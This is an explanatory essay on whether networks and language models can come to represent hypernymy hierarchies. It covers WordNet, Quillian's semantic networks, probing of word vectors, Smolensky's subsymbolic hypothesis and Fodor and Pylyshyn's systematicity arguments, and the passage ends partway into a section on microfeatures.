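# Can a network that learns from word statistics come to hold a hierarchy of categories? Hypernymy in language models and the connectionist debate

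## What is a hypernymy hierarchy, and what would it mean for a network to have one?

A hypernymy hierarchy, or taxonomy, arranges word meanings by the relation "is a kind of". A bird is a kind of animal, so "animal" is a hypernym of "bird", and "bird" is a hyponym of "animal". Biologists and lexicographers build such hierarchies by hand. One tradition in psychology and artificial intelligence holds that the mind stores similar hierarchies as symbols joined by explicit links. Connectionism, which tries to explain cognition through networks of simple numerical units, holds that hierarchical order can arise without explicit links. Language models have become a test case for this disagreement because they are networks that learn from text without being given a taxonomy.

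Seven words are enough to show how the relation works:

```
organism
├── animal
│   ├── bird
│   └── fish
└── plant
    ├── tree
    └── flower
```

### Formal properties

The notation x < y means "x is a kind of y". The relation is asymmetric: if x < y, then y < x is false. A bird is a kind of animal, so an animal is not a kind of bird. The relation is also transitive: if x < y and y < z, then x < z. A tree is a kind of plant and a plant is a kind of organism, so a tree is a kind of organism. The drawing has six lines, but the relation holds for ten pairs because transitivity also puts bird, fish, tree and flower under organism. The seven words form 42 ordered pairs, and the relation does not hold for the other 32.

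A relation can be asymmetric and transitive without forming a tree. "Older than" is both, and it orders people in a single line. In a tree, a category can have several subcategories, but each item has at most one immediate hypernym. Most English nouns fit this pattern, though a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture, so the full structure is strictly a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree.

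A hypernymy hierarchy is useful because it supports property inheritance, the inference that what is true of a category is true of its members. Someone who learns that animals breathe doesn't have to learn separately that birds and owls do. Many inherited properties are defaults that a more specific fact can override. For example, birds generally fly, but penguins do not. Properties must also be attached to the right category, because if wheels are assigned to vehicles in general, sleds will wrongly inherit them.

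That last example comes from *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), which describes the database that most studies of hypernymy use as their standard of correctness. A group at Princeton University began building WordNet in 1985. Its basic entry is a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning, and labelled pointers join each set to its hypernyms and hyponyms. WordNet treats x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, reported that the database held more than 118,000 word forms, 90,000 senses and 116,000 pointers.

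Two features of WordNet affect any comparison with a network. First, it links meanings, whereas text contains only spellings. "Plant" names both a living thing and a factory, and only the living thing belongs in the small tree. Second, WordNet makes finer distinctions than everyday usage. It places finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate between "canary" and "animal". It also places "cat" above "house cat" and "big cat", although Miller and colleagues concede that most people think of the house cat first. A network that departs from WordNet on such points may simply have learned how people talk.

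### Relations that resemble hypernymy

Similarity comes in degrees, and theorists usually treat it as symmetric. A bird and a fish are fairly similar, but neither is a kind of the other.

Part-whole relations are closer in form to hypernymy, because they also run in one direction and build hierarchies. A finger is part of a hand, a hand is part of an arm, and an arm is part of a body. But the relation often isn't transitive. A door has a handle and a house has a door, yet "the house has a handle" sounds wrong. A branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but few people would call the branch part of the forest. Miller and colleagues report one explanation, that "part of" covers several relations (a component of an object, a member of a collection, the stuff a thing consists of) and that transitivity fails when a chain switches between them. Parts also don't inherit properties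 from their wholes the way kinds inherit them from broader kinds. A petal is part of a flower and a flower is a plant, but a petal is not a plant.

"Dog" and "bone" are thematically linked because dogs and bones appear in the same scenes. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) list this among several reasons why two words may have similar patterns of use, along with being opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", or a whole and its part, such as "car" and "wheel". Only hypernymy supports inheritance. If dogs have a certain hormone, corgis presumably have it too, but bones do not. A learner that works from patterns of word use encounters all these relations mixed together and has to separate hypernymy from the rest.

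### The symbolic model

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Ross Quillian wanted to build a program that could understand text, and he needed a compact way to store its knowledge. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net* (Bell and Quillian, 1969) describes a format in which each concept is a list of pointers. The first must lead to the concept's "superset", which is its hypernym, and any others lead to properties. The superset of JOE-SMITH might be MAN, the superset of MAN might be PERSON, and the superset of PERSON might be ANIMAL. Facts about animals don't have to be repeated for each concept below ANIMAL, so much of the knowledge in the memory is implicit, and a program has to derive it when needed.

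The psychologist Allan Collins saw this as a possible theory of human memory. Suppose that "has skin" is stored with animal, "can fly" with bird, and "can sing" with canary, one level below bird. To check "A canary has skin", the search starts with the properties stored at canary. It finds no match there, follows the pointer to bird, fails again, and succeeds at animal. Exceptions are stored with the concept they apply to. The fact that ostriches cannot fly is stored with ostrich, so a search starting there finds it before reaching the general fact that birds can fly.

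If the mechanism is right, each step up the hierarchy should take extra time. Collins and Quillian tested this in 1969 by timing how long people took to press a button judging a sentence true or false. "A canary can sing" took the least time, "A canary can fly" took longer, and "A canary has skin" took the longest. Each further level added about 75 milliseconds, according to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a teaching manual.

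Later experiments challenged this result. Robin and ostrich are each one link below bird in the model, but people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird". This is a typicality effect: people confirm good examples of a category faster than poor ones, even when the number of links is the same. People also confirm "An animal can move" faster than "An animal has ears", though the model should store both properties in the same place. Many psychologists concluded that Quillian was wrong. In the rival account, feature comparison, a person judges whether an ostrich is a bird by checking how well the features of ostriches match those of birds, without using stored links. This directly explains typicality effects.

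Collins and Elizabeth Loftus added assumptions to Quillian's theory in 1975 to accommodate the typicality findings, which weakened the original prediction about distance. Miller and colleagues kept the inheritance system but stopped treating reaction times as a measure of distance within it. They suggested that reaction times reflect how people use words rather than how meanings are organised. They may be right, but the hierarchy then loses the evidence that first supported it.

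People have a lifetime of associations with familiar words such as "canary", which makes the dispute hard to settle by testing them on those words. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, therefore taught people invented hierarchies. In one experiment the hierarchy was implicit in the colours, sizes and positions of shapes. Another used nested categories of artificial bugs, and a third taught a tree of new categories. None of the three produced the pattern that Collins and Quillian's model predicts. The pattern appeared only in a fourth experiment, where people memorised the hierarchy as pairs of new category names. The authors concluded that people can store a hierarchy and infer from it, but that doing so "is difficult and avoided whenever possible".

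They do not dismiss inference altogether. If a friend gets a muffelet, and all you know is that a muffelet is a kind of dog, you will expect it to have four legs and perhaps to chew slippers. You know of no muffelet features to compare, so you must infer this from the category. The human evidence points to a well-specified mechanism that people can use but often do not. It would be a mistake to treat the stored tree as an established fact about people and to fault networks for lacking it.

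### Networks, language models and word vectors

A connectionist network consists of units that hold numbers and weighted connections between them, with no pointer from "canary" to "bird". Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Numbers enter at one end, usually travel through several layers of units, and leave at the other. To train the network, a program compares the output with the desired output, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, no single weight holds the fact that canaries have skin, because the same weights are also used for facts about fish and flowers. Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of connectionism, described such systems at a "subsymbolic" level, where single units have values but do not stand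 for words.

A language model of the usual kind is a large network that learns to predict the next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model assigns each word a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as its input. This is the word's embedding. The layers of the network transform and combine the vectors of the text so far into an output vector h. Each possible next word w also has an unembedding vector u_w, and the model scores the word by multiplying h and u_w entry by entry and adding up the products. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

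$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_w)}{\sum_v \exp(h \cdot u_v)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts all the weights and vectors to make the actual next word more probable. This procedure doesn't explicitly use categories. But "wings" is a likely continuation of both "the owl spread its" and "the robin spread its", so training tends to push the vectors of "owl" and "robin" towards each other.

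A vector gives a position in a space of many dimensions, and researchers often measure how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A category's vector can be closer to a non-member's vector than to a member's, so closeness does not establish hypernymy. Rodriguez and colleagues used one set of vectors that other researchers had fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three things. In that set, bird is closer to bee (a cosine of 0.92) than to penguin (0.82). In a second set, built from a language model's vectors, "vehicle" is closer to "headlight" (0.82) than to "hot-air balloon" (0.59).

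There is a more basic obstacle too. The cosine of x with y equals the cosine of y with x, so no cosine can tell a hypernym from its hyponym. A measure that can do so has to treat the two words differently. Subtracting one vector from the other is an option, since the result changes sign when the words trade places. If a single direction in the space stood for generality, though, it would rank all seven words in a line, as age ranks people, and put bird either above or below plant. The branches need further dimensions. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, discuss a richer measure from research on knowledge graphs, the bilinear score

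$$\phi(w, v) = e_w^{T} W e_v$$

where e_w and e_v are the two words' vectors and W is a matrix of learned numbers. Unless W is symmetric, the score can change when w and v change places.

### What "the hierarchy emerged" may mean

The most modest claim is that someone can read the hierarchy from the model's vectors. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier or linear map trained to recover a property from those vectors, using WordNet for the right answers. Success on pairs the probe has already seen proves little, because the probe may have memorised them. In 2020, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested a probe on new pairs, using vectors from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. According to Cao and colleagues, the probe's accuracy exceeded 0.90 when only the hypernym was new to it, but fell below 0.60, near chance, when both words were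 new. The formal properties of hypernymy provide further tests. A probe that accepts "bird, animal" should reject "animal, bird". To test transitivity, Cao and colleagues argue that training should include only direct links. In the small tree, that means training on the six drawn lines and testing on the four pairs that follow from them. Passing all these tests shows only that the information is present in the vectors. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to alter the relevant part of the vectors and see whether the model's output changes.

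Another claim, this one about behaviour, is that the model answers "is a" questions correctly. This can be tested with questions whose answers are known, but the test depends heavily on which false pairs it includes. "Is a sofa a bird?" is too easy. "Is a bee a bird?" catches a model that relies on similarity, and "Is every animal a bird?" catches one that has learned the association but not its direction. Even correct answers don't show what mechanism produced them. A lookup list of the ten true pairs would be enough to answer every question about the small tree without any hierarchy, though it would be no use for a word outside the list.

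The strongest claim is that the model applies the relation as a rule when it reasons, whatever the content. Testing this requires properties the model has learned nothing about, since it may have learned that robins fly without inferring it from anything about birds. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore use made-up words, asking whether robins are daxable given that birds are daxable. A system that follows the rule should answer yes for penguins as readily as for robins, and no for bees, even if they score as highly birdlike. It should also answer no when the two properties differ, for example when asked whether robins "have feps" given that birds are daxable. People do not meet this standard, because they extend new properties more readily to typical members of a category. A model that answers yes more readily for robins than for penguins is therefore not following the rule, but it is behaving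 much as people do.

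## What did Smolensky claim about symbols and networks?

Between the view that the mind stores a taxonomy as explicit links and the view that it stores nothing of the kind, there is room for a third. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a description in terms of symbols and rules can be approximately true of a network that contains neither. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with commentaries by other researchers and a reply. Smolensky wanted to state a position clearly, not to prove it, and he began with five doubts about connectionist models:

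- (1a) It is "far from clear" whether they "have adequate computational power to perform high-level cognitive tasks".
- (1b) It is equally unclear that they "offer a sound basis for modeling human cognitive performance".
- (1c) Because they are hard to analyse, it is unclear that they "can contribute to the study of human competence", meaning what people can do in principle, as opposed to how they perform on a given occasion.
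- (1d) It is unclear that networks like those of 1988 "can offer a sound basis for modeling neural computation".
- (1e) Even if connectionism succeeds, many existing research strategies "would remain viable and productive".

Smolensky had doubts, but he also had large hopes, including that connectionist models would probably bring the greatest progress on the mind/body problem in several thousand years.

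### Following rules and having skills

Smolensky starts by distinguishing two ways of using knowledge. In the first, people put knowledge into words, as scientists, legislatures and organisations do, so that others, including novices, can follow the same steps and reach the same result. He calls the part of the mind that follows such steps the conscious rule interpreter. A student who has memorised "echidnas are monotremes" and "monotremes are mammals" uses this interpreter to work out that echidnas are mammals. Smolensky accepts that an ordinary computer program models this process well.

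The intuitive processor does nearly everything else, including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of an expert. People can see that a robin is a bird without consciously consulting a rule. Smolensky rejects hypothesis 4, which he calls the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. On this view, intuition also works by interpreting rules, but without awareness. According to part 4a, the intuitive processor runs through language-like rules in sequence. According to part 4b, the symbols in those rules stand for the same concepts that people use when they think about the task consciously. Quillian's memory model, with its pointers from one everyday concept to another, fits both parts.

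Smolensky admits that he offers no argument against hypothesis 4. He only lists connectionists' disappointments with it: the programs built on it were brittle, common sense had proved hard to express as rules, and the hypothesis had yielded almost no insight into the brain. These are problems with the research results up to then, and a better symbolic program could resolve them.

### The subsymbolic hypothesis

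In place of hypothesis 4 Smolensky puts hypothesis 8, which has three parts. Part 8a describes the machinery. The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one per unit, and a differential equation governs how they change. A typical equation of this kind is

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = -a_i + f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j\Big)$$

where a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The activity of each unit drifts towards a value that depends on its weighted input. The weights hold the system's knowledge, and during learning a second equation changes them.

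In part 8b, Smolensky claims that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. He thinks that a network with one unit per word, in which a unit for "bird" is joined to a unit for "feathers", could explain simple effects, such as how quickly people name words, but not question answering or judgements of grammar. His reason is that a network's operations are simple, so its representations have to be complex, whereas a symbolic program can give its symbols simple meanings because it performs complex operations on them.

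Smolensky's example comes from a debate with Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism. Pylyshyn suggested finding the network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky imagined that the features of the full cup include "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the handle but leaves the porcelain, so the remainder represents coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different remainder. The patterns for coffee share a family resemblance, and no single pattern is the symbol for coffee. Smolensky claimed that they are similar enough to function nearly as identical copies of a symbol would. Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that this was enough to explain the structure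 of thought.

Part 8c separates Smolensky from his opponents. It states that "complete, formal, and precise" descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the level of units. A description in terms of concepts will leave something out, be informal, or hold only approximately. In his reply, he explains that an exact description in terms of concepts may exist in principle, but that it would be too unwieldy for building models or making predictions.

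Smolensky must therefore reject hypothesis 10, that a good network merely runs a symbolic program on unusual hardware. If that were so, exact laws would hold at the level of symbols, and he says that connectionism would have suffered "a genuine defeat". The dispute is about the level at which exact laws of thought hold, and the choice of machine doesn't settle it. It remains a real dispute even though an ordinary computer and a network can simulate each other, because the symbols in a program that simulates a network stand for activities and weights, not for birds or coffee.

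In a commentary on Smolensky's article, Alan Prince and Steven Pinker pointed out that linguists' symbolic theories have long used features finer than words, for instance to describe speech sounds. Smolensky agreed that the fineness of the features is independent of the kind of processing. His hypothesis combines fine-grained features with numerical processing, and he had deliberately left formal linguistics out of what he called the symbolic paradigm.

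### How soft constraints produce rule-like behaviour

Smolensky treats each connection as a soft constraint, a preference that other connections can outweigh. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit stands for a word. A "flies" unit receives +2 from "bird" and −3 from "penguin", and it switches on if the total is positive. With only "bird" active, the total is 2 and "flies" switches on. When "penguin" becomes active too, the total is −1 and "flies" switches off. The result depends on the total, not on either connection alone, so the same sum produces both default properties and their exceptions. An added fact can therefore reverse a conclusion, which logicians call nonmonotonic inference.

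Smolensky's main demonstration is a model he built with Mary Riley of an expert's intuitions about one simple electric circuit. The model answers questions such as what happens to the voltages if a particular resistance increases.

1. A set of feature units represents whether the current, each voltage and each resistance goes up, goes down or stays the same. The question fixes some of these units, and the network has to fill in the rest.
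2. A second set, the knowledge atoms, represents combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Take Ohm's law, which says that voltage equals current times resistance. Three quantities that can each change in three ways give 27 combinations, and the law allows 13 of them. It allows the current and the voltage to fall while the resistance stays the same, but it does not allow the voltage to fall while the other two rise. No unit contains Ohm's law, because the law is spread over all the atoms for its allowed combinations.
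3. Connections run in both directions between each atom and the features in its combination. An active atom pushes its features towards the values it needs, and features that already have those values push the atom towards activity.
4. The units change their values hundreds of times, partly at random. A quantity called harmony, H, measures how well a whole state x of the network satisfies the constraints, and the probability of a state depends on it:

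$$p(x) \propto e^{H(x)/T}$$

5. T, the computational temperature, sets the amount of randomness and falls towards zero as the network works. If the best state has a harmony 1 higher than its nearest rival, it is about 2.7 times as probable when T is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when T is 0.1. A mild preference has become a near certainty.
6. As the temperature falls, parts of the network commit themselves to parts of the answer. These commitments come in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program that reasons from the known quantities to the unknown ones.

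The network does not have the laws of circuits written inside it, but it appears to when given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, because it then provably reaches the right answer. Its behavior under other conditions shows the difference. If the problem contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, whereas in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the problem contains too little information, the network settles on one of several states that obey the laws. If time is short, errors become gradually more likely.

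The designers put the circuit knowledge in by hand, so the model shows that soft constraints can produce rule-like competence, but not that a network would learn it. A model of rooms by Smolensky, David Rumelhart and others comes closer to learning. People described imagined rooms using a list of 40 features, and the researchers computed the connections from the statistics of those descriptions. Given a ceiling and an oven, the network infers a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace or computer. It has no unit for "bathroom" or "office". Each kind of room is a peak of harmony, and a bathroom without a bathtub has lower harmony. Smolensky generalises from this that categories are attractors, states towards which neighbouring states move.

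### What "approximately true" means

Smolensky relies on a comparison between quantum and classical mechanics. Newton's laws are not exactly true, but physicists can derive from quantum mechanics when the laws hold and how closely. In his reply, Smolensky calls this relation refinement, to distinguish it from implementation. A machine that implements a programming language follows that language's rules exactly. Quantum mechanics does not implement Newton's laws, because phenomena that can be described in Newton's terms still depart from those laws.

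In the same way, he argues, symbolic descriptions of a network should become accurate in the limit, as the network gains units or stronger connections, has more time to settle or learn, and stores patterns that overlap less. The reply contains a table of positions on this question, three of which matter most here.

| Position | Laws stated in symbols | Laws stated in units and weights |
|---|---|---|
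| Networks implement symbols | exactly correct | exactly correct, but irrelevant to how the mind is organised |
| Networks make symbols dispensable | folklore | exactly correct |
| Smolensky's own: symbolic descriptions are approximately true | approximately correct | exactly correct |

If the first position is right about a taxonomy, something in the network must work exactly like a pointer from "owl" to "bird". If the second is right, a tree of categories explains nothing about the network's answers. If Smolensky is right, the tree predicts most of the answers, and the activity patterns explain the rest, as well as why the tree predicts the others.

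The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, in their commentary on Smolensky's article, argued that there is no middle position. Either the structure that a symbolic theory describes guides the processing, and the network implements the theory, or it doesn't, and the theory gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Smolensky replied that similar patterns can have similar effects, as the patterns for coffee do, so a structure can guide processing approximately. This seems logically right, but it leaves open how good the approximation is in any actual network.

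David Touretzky, who built connectionist models himself, asked whether the inexactness matters. A thermostat follows the rule "if the room is colder than the set temperature, turn on the furnace", and nobody gives up that rule because the thermostat's contacts bounce for a few milliseconds when they close. Touretzky saw no convincing evidence yet that departures from rules in language were any more important than the bounce. Smolensky answered that a theorist should derive the bounce from the equations, including how long it lasts and under what conditions the rule fails altogether. By that standard, connectionists have to predict when a network will break a rule, not just observe that it sometimes does.

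### Would the symbols still exist?

The philosopher Stephen Stich criticized Smolensky from the opposite direction in *From connectionism to eliminativism*. If Smolensky is right that exact laws exist only at the level of units, then symbolic theories are false, as classical mechanics is. That leaves open whether the things they describe exist. Planets exist even though Ptolemy was badly wrong about them. But caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists used to explain heat, does not exist, although the theory guided successful research for decades.

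Stich thinks mental symbols are like caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat and later found not to exist. In a symbolic model, someone who learns about echidnas gains a new, separate item that refers to echidnas, and someone who changes their mind about a sentence adds a "not" to a stored structure. When a network learns either thing, weights change throughout, and typically no identifiable group of units comes to refer to echidnas. He concedes that deciding when two things are too different to count as the same is a "judgment call".

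Smolensky replied that although caloric disappeared, thermodynamics survived, and the theory of molecular motion explained why its laws hold. Symbols might likewise survive as something more abstract than stored items, emerging from interactions between units. The two men are defending different claims, since the survival of the laws did not restore belief in caloric as a fluid. Whether anything in a network deserves to be called its symbol for "echidna" depends on whether researchers can find a stable pattern that functions as a symbol. Stich expected that they would not, a prediction that experiments can test.

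### Relations between things

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1987) asked what networks can represent, rather than how they learn. All the inputs to the room model are properties of one room, such as containing a stove. But a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, and a closet may be a small windowless room that adjoins only a bedroom. The model cannot express "between" or "adjoins", and McCarthy suspected that adding them would mean replacing the network with a new one. The model can treat bathrooms as a category, but it also cannot express the taxonomic statement "a bathroom is a kind of room", because that relates two categories.

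Smolensky accepted most of the criticism. He wrote that researchers struggled to build a representation that was barely adequate for one task, and had to scrap the model if the task grew even slightly. But he denied that networks are limited to properties of single things. A unit can stand for the combination of a role and whatever fills it, an idea he was developing into tensor product representations.

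In the version printed with Smolensky's article, McCarthy added an example about new facts. NETtalk, a network that turns written English into speech, needs considerable training to adjust its 20,000 weights, but a person who hears that Q in Chinese names sounds like "ch", and X like "sh", can use this immediately. Smolensky explains this with both processors. The person stores the sentence about Q in memory as a rule. When they read a Chinese name, the intuitive processor fails to settle quickly on a pronunciation, which leaves time for the other, slower processor to apply the rule. With practice, the intuitive processor's weights change until the rule is no longer needed.

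From this he predicted that readers would at first be aware of using the rule, that other conscious tasks would interfere with it, and that people would make more mistakes if the new rule concerned letters such as T and K, which English readers pronounce without hesitation. He did not know whether a network could store a rule after one exposure. For taxonomies, his proposal implies that a person or network may store the same fact both as a sentence, which supports step-by-step inference, and as a similarity between patterns. That would fit Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic's finding that people can reason from a memorised hierarchy but avoid doing so, though Smolensky did not predict this.

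### Emergence, twenty years on

McClelland (2010) recounts that the nineteenth-century writer George Henry Lewes called an effect "resultant" if it is the sum or difference of the forces behind it, and "emergent" if it cannot be reduced to them in that way. Linear and nonlinear networks differ in a closely parallel way. Smolensky notes that in a purely linear network, patterns obey laws of exactly the same form as single units do. In nonlinear networks, which are the interesting ones, the match is only approximate.

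McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, made emergence the general principle of connectionism. Ants carry dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and this produces an elaborate system of tunnels that no ant has planned. They think that the structure of thought arises in a comparable way. Their opponents were now researchers who model the mind as choosing the most probable structure, such as a tree, from a set of candidates, rather than Quillian's successors. They object that a tree fitted to the animal kingdom misses what predatory birds, fish and mammals have in common, because those similarities cut across its branches. The weights of a network can approximate a tree, some other structure, or a blend of structures.

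They illustrate this with a network that receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to produce the completions "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing" without being given a tree of categories. Early in training its patterns separate plants from animals, and later the different kinds of animal and plant. When the relation is "can", the patterns for all the plants become very similar, because growing is the only thing that plants do. Partway through training the network labels a goat a "dog", because dogs were the most common animals in its examples and it has not yet separated the two. The experimenters supply the facts as ready-made propositions, however, so the network does not have to extract them from ordinary text.

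McClelland and colleagues are harsher about symbols than Smolensky was. They call hypotheses and data structures "sometimes helpful but often misleading approximate characterizations", which few physicists would say of Newton's laws. Their best example is an error that babies make at eight to ten months. After repeatedly finding a toy in one place, babies keep reaching there even when they have watched someone hide it in another. The traditional explanation is that they lack the belief that objects exist independently of their own actions. But the error can occur when nobody has hidden a toy, and it can disappear when the experimenter changes the baby's posture. Explaining this error in terms of beliefs is misleading, but that doesn't show that describing word knowledge as a taxonomy is misleading too. The goat error is easier to describe with a taxonomy than without one.

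McClelland and colleagues also dispute their opponents' suggestion that one statement can radically rearrange a person's beliefs, as if hearing that dolphins are mammals and not fish would reorganise everything the listener knows about animals. They argue that people can memorise such a fact at once, but that deep reorganisation takes years and coexists with knowledge that contradicts it.

### Predictions for a learned taxonomy

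One consequence of Smolensky's hypotheses is that a network that has learned which things are kinds of which should show graded membership. If "bird" is an attractor, robins should lie close to its peak and penguins further out, so the network should classify robins more reliably. This matches the typicality effects in people, but it cannot settle the dispute, because feature comparison also predicts it and a programmer can attach numerical strengths to symbolic links. The idea of an attractor also does not carry over directly to language models, because the usual kind of language model does not keep running until it settles into a stable state.

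Smolensky's account also implies that the pattern for "bird" should differ between a sentence about a telephone wire and one about an oven, and that the two patterns should support partly different inferences. A language model's embedding for a word is the same in every sentence, so this prediction applies to the vectors in later layers. A probe trained to recognise hypernyms in one kind of sentence should lose some accuracy in another.

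The most informative prediction is that the network will behave almost as if it followed the rule of inheritance, and that its failures will follow a pattern. It should fail more often where a non-member resembles the members, where the evidence conflicts, or where it had little training. Exceptions should also follow a pattern. McClelland (2015) observes that exceptions in language tend to share part of the regular pattern and to come in clusters, like the past tenses "kept" and "slept". Similarly, penguins and ostriches do not fly, but they have feathers and lay eggs like other birds. If a network implemented the tree exactly, similarity should make no difference, and its occasional errors would be unrelated to meaning.

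Reducing the overlap between patterns should bring a network closer to the rule, but the network uses the overlap between "robin" and "owl" to extend a fact about one to the other. McClelland and colleagues describe the same conflict in memory. Networks with overlapping patterns lose old knowledge when they must learn new, inconsistent facts quickly, while networks with very sparse patterns learn quickly but generalise poorly. A network that relies on similarity alone should therefore become more exact about its taxonomy only by losing some of its ability to generalise, a trade-off that a stored tree would not have.

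## Why did Fodor and Pylyshyn say networks could not explain symbolic thought?

Smolensky thought a network could come close to following symbolic rules without containing symbols. His critics replied that he had left out the most important fact about symbols, which is that they combine into larger symbols that contain them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B".

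The classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, the machine writes P. The network has a node labelled "A and B" connected to two others, labelled "A" and "B". When the "A and B" node becomes active, it activates the other two.

Both machines infer "A" from "A and B", but they do it differently. On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the classical machine copies out that part. The network's "A and B" node has no parts. Only its label does, and the label is there for human readers. Swapping the labels would not change how the network behaves, while swapping the symbols on the tape would change what the classical machine does. The classical rule also covers expressions that are new to the machine. Given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", the machine writes "A or B or C", whereas the network would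 need another node and more connections.

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system as one whose complex representations have meaningful parts and whose processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Such a system does not have to store its rules as sentences, because an engineer can wire the whole program into the machine. Much of Smolensky's case against unconscious rules therefore does not apply to their view. They also think it does not matter whether a concept occupies one unit or a pattern over many, since a pattern can cover a thousand units without any part of it meaning anything.

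### Four arguments from human thought

The oldest argument, productivity, comes from linguistics:

1. People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences and think an unlimited number of thoughts.
2. A finite brain can do this only by building thoughts from a limited stock of parts.
3. So mental representations have parts.

People understand only a finite number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in memory and not in their knowledge of the language. A classical machine fits this account because a longer tape gives it more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network alters the connections, which are its program. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland refused to set memory limits aside, pointing out that hardly anyone can follow "The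 man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". But everyone can follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which can also be extended indefinitely. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they had the stronger argument here, but they did not want their case to depend on it.

They rely mainly on systematicity, which requires no claim about infinity:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
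2. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts, this is what one would expect. If each thought is a separate node, there is no reason for the two abilities to go together.
3. So the thoughts consist of the same parts, and the mind is not a network of such nodes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a mind without this property to a traveller with a phrase book. The traveller might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that animals don't either. On their view, an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

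The compositionality argument adds that thoughts which go together in this way are also related in meaning. That requires "girl" to contribute roughly the same meaning to both sentences about John. "Brown cow" works this way, since whatever is a brown cow is brown and is a cow. "Kicked the bucket", in the sense of dying, does not. Smolensky had said that the patterns for coffee in different contexts share only a family resemblance, and they answer with an inference:

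- Turtles are slower than rabbits.
- Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
- So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

"Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply "turtles are slower than Ferraris" only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. A merely similar meaning isn't enough, even if both relations are transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't show whether turtles are slower than Ferraris. The same objection applies to a taxonomy. "An owl is a kind of bird" and "a bird is a kind of animal" imply "an owl is a kind of animal" only if "a kind of" stands for the same relation in all three sentences.

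Finally, Fodor and Pylyshyn appealed to the coherence of inference. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it when the sentence lists three people, or four. A classical machine handles all these cases with one operation. A network could have any pattern of gaps, such as succeeding with two people and four but failing with three. It could even draw the inference only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week.

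### The dilemma

A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this choice would not explain systematicity, because a theory of the mind has to identify the mechanism that makes every natural mind systematic. They say the only known mechanism is classical architecture.

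A connectionist theory of thought is therefore inadequate if its networks do not explain systematicity. If they explain it by running a symbolic system, the theory describes how the brain implements symbols, and the symbolic theory of thought is correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to a theory of implementation, but they think psychologists would learn as little about thinking from it as geologists learn about rivers from a theory of molecules. An ordinary computer is also physically a network of elements that pass signals and switch at thresholds, and no one concludes from this that its programs work by association.

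Fodor and Pylyshyn consider two other positions a connectionist could take. The first is to accept that representations have parts but insist that only association operates on them. They attribute this position to David Hume and say it amounts to "having the can but not the opener", because association does not respond to structure. The second is to claim only that networks explain statistical inference, which they doubt is a large part of thinking.

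### Cups, handles and owls

Smolensky's networks represent a concept through many small features, which he and others called microfeatures. A bachelor, for instance, might be marked plus for "adult", "human" and "male", and minus for "married". If the pattern for CUP includes a unit for "has a handle", the concept can seem to have parts after all, including the handle.

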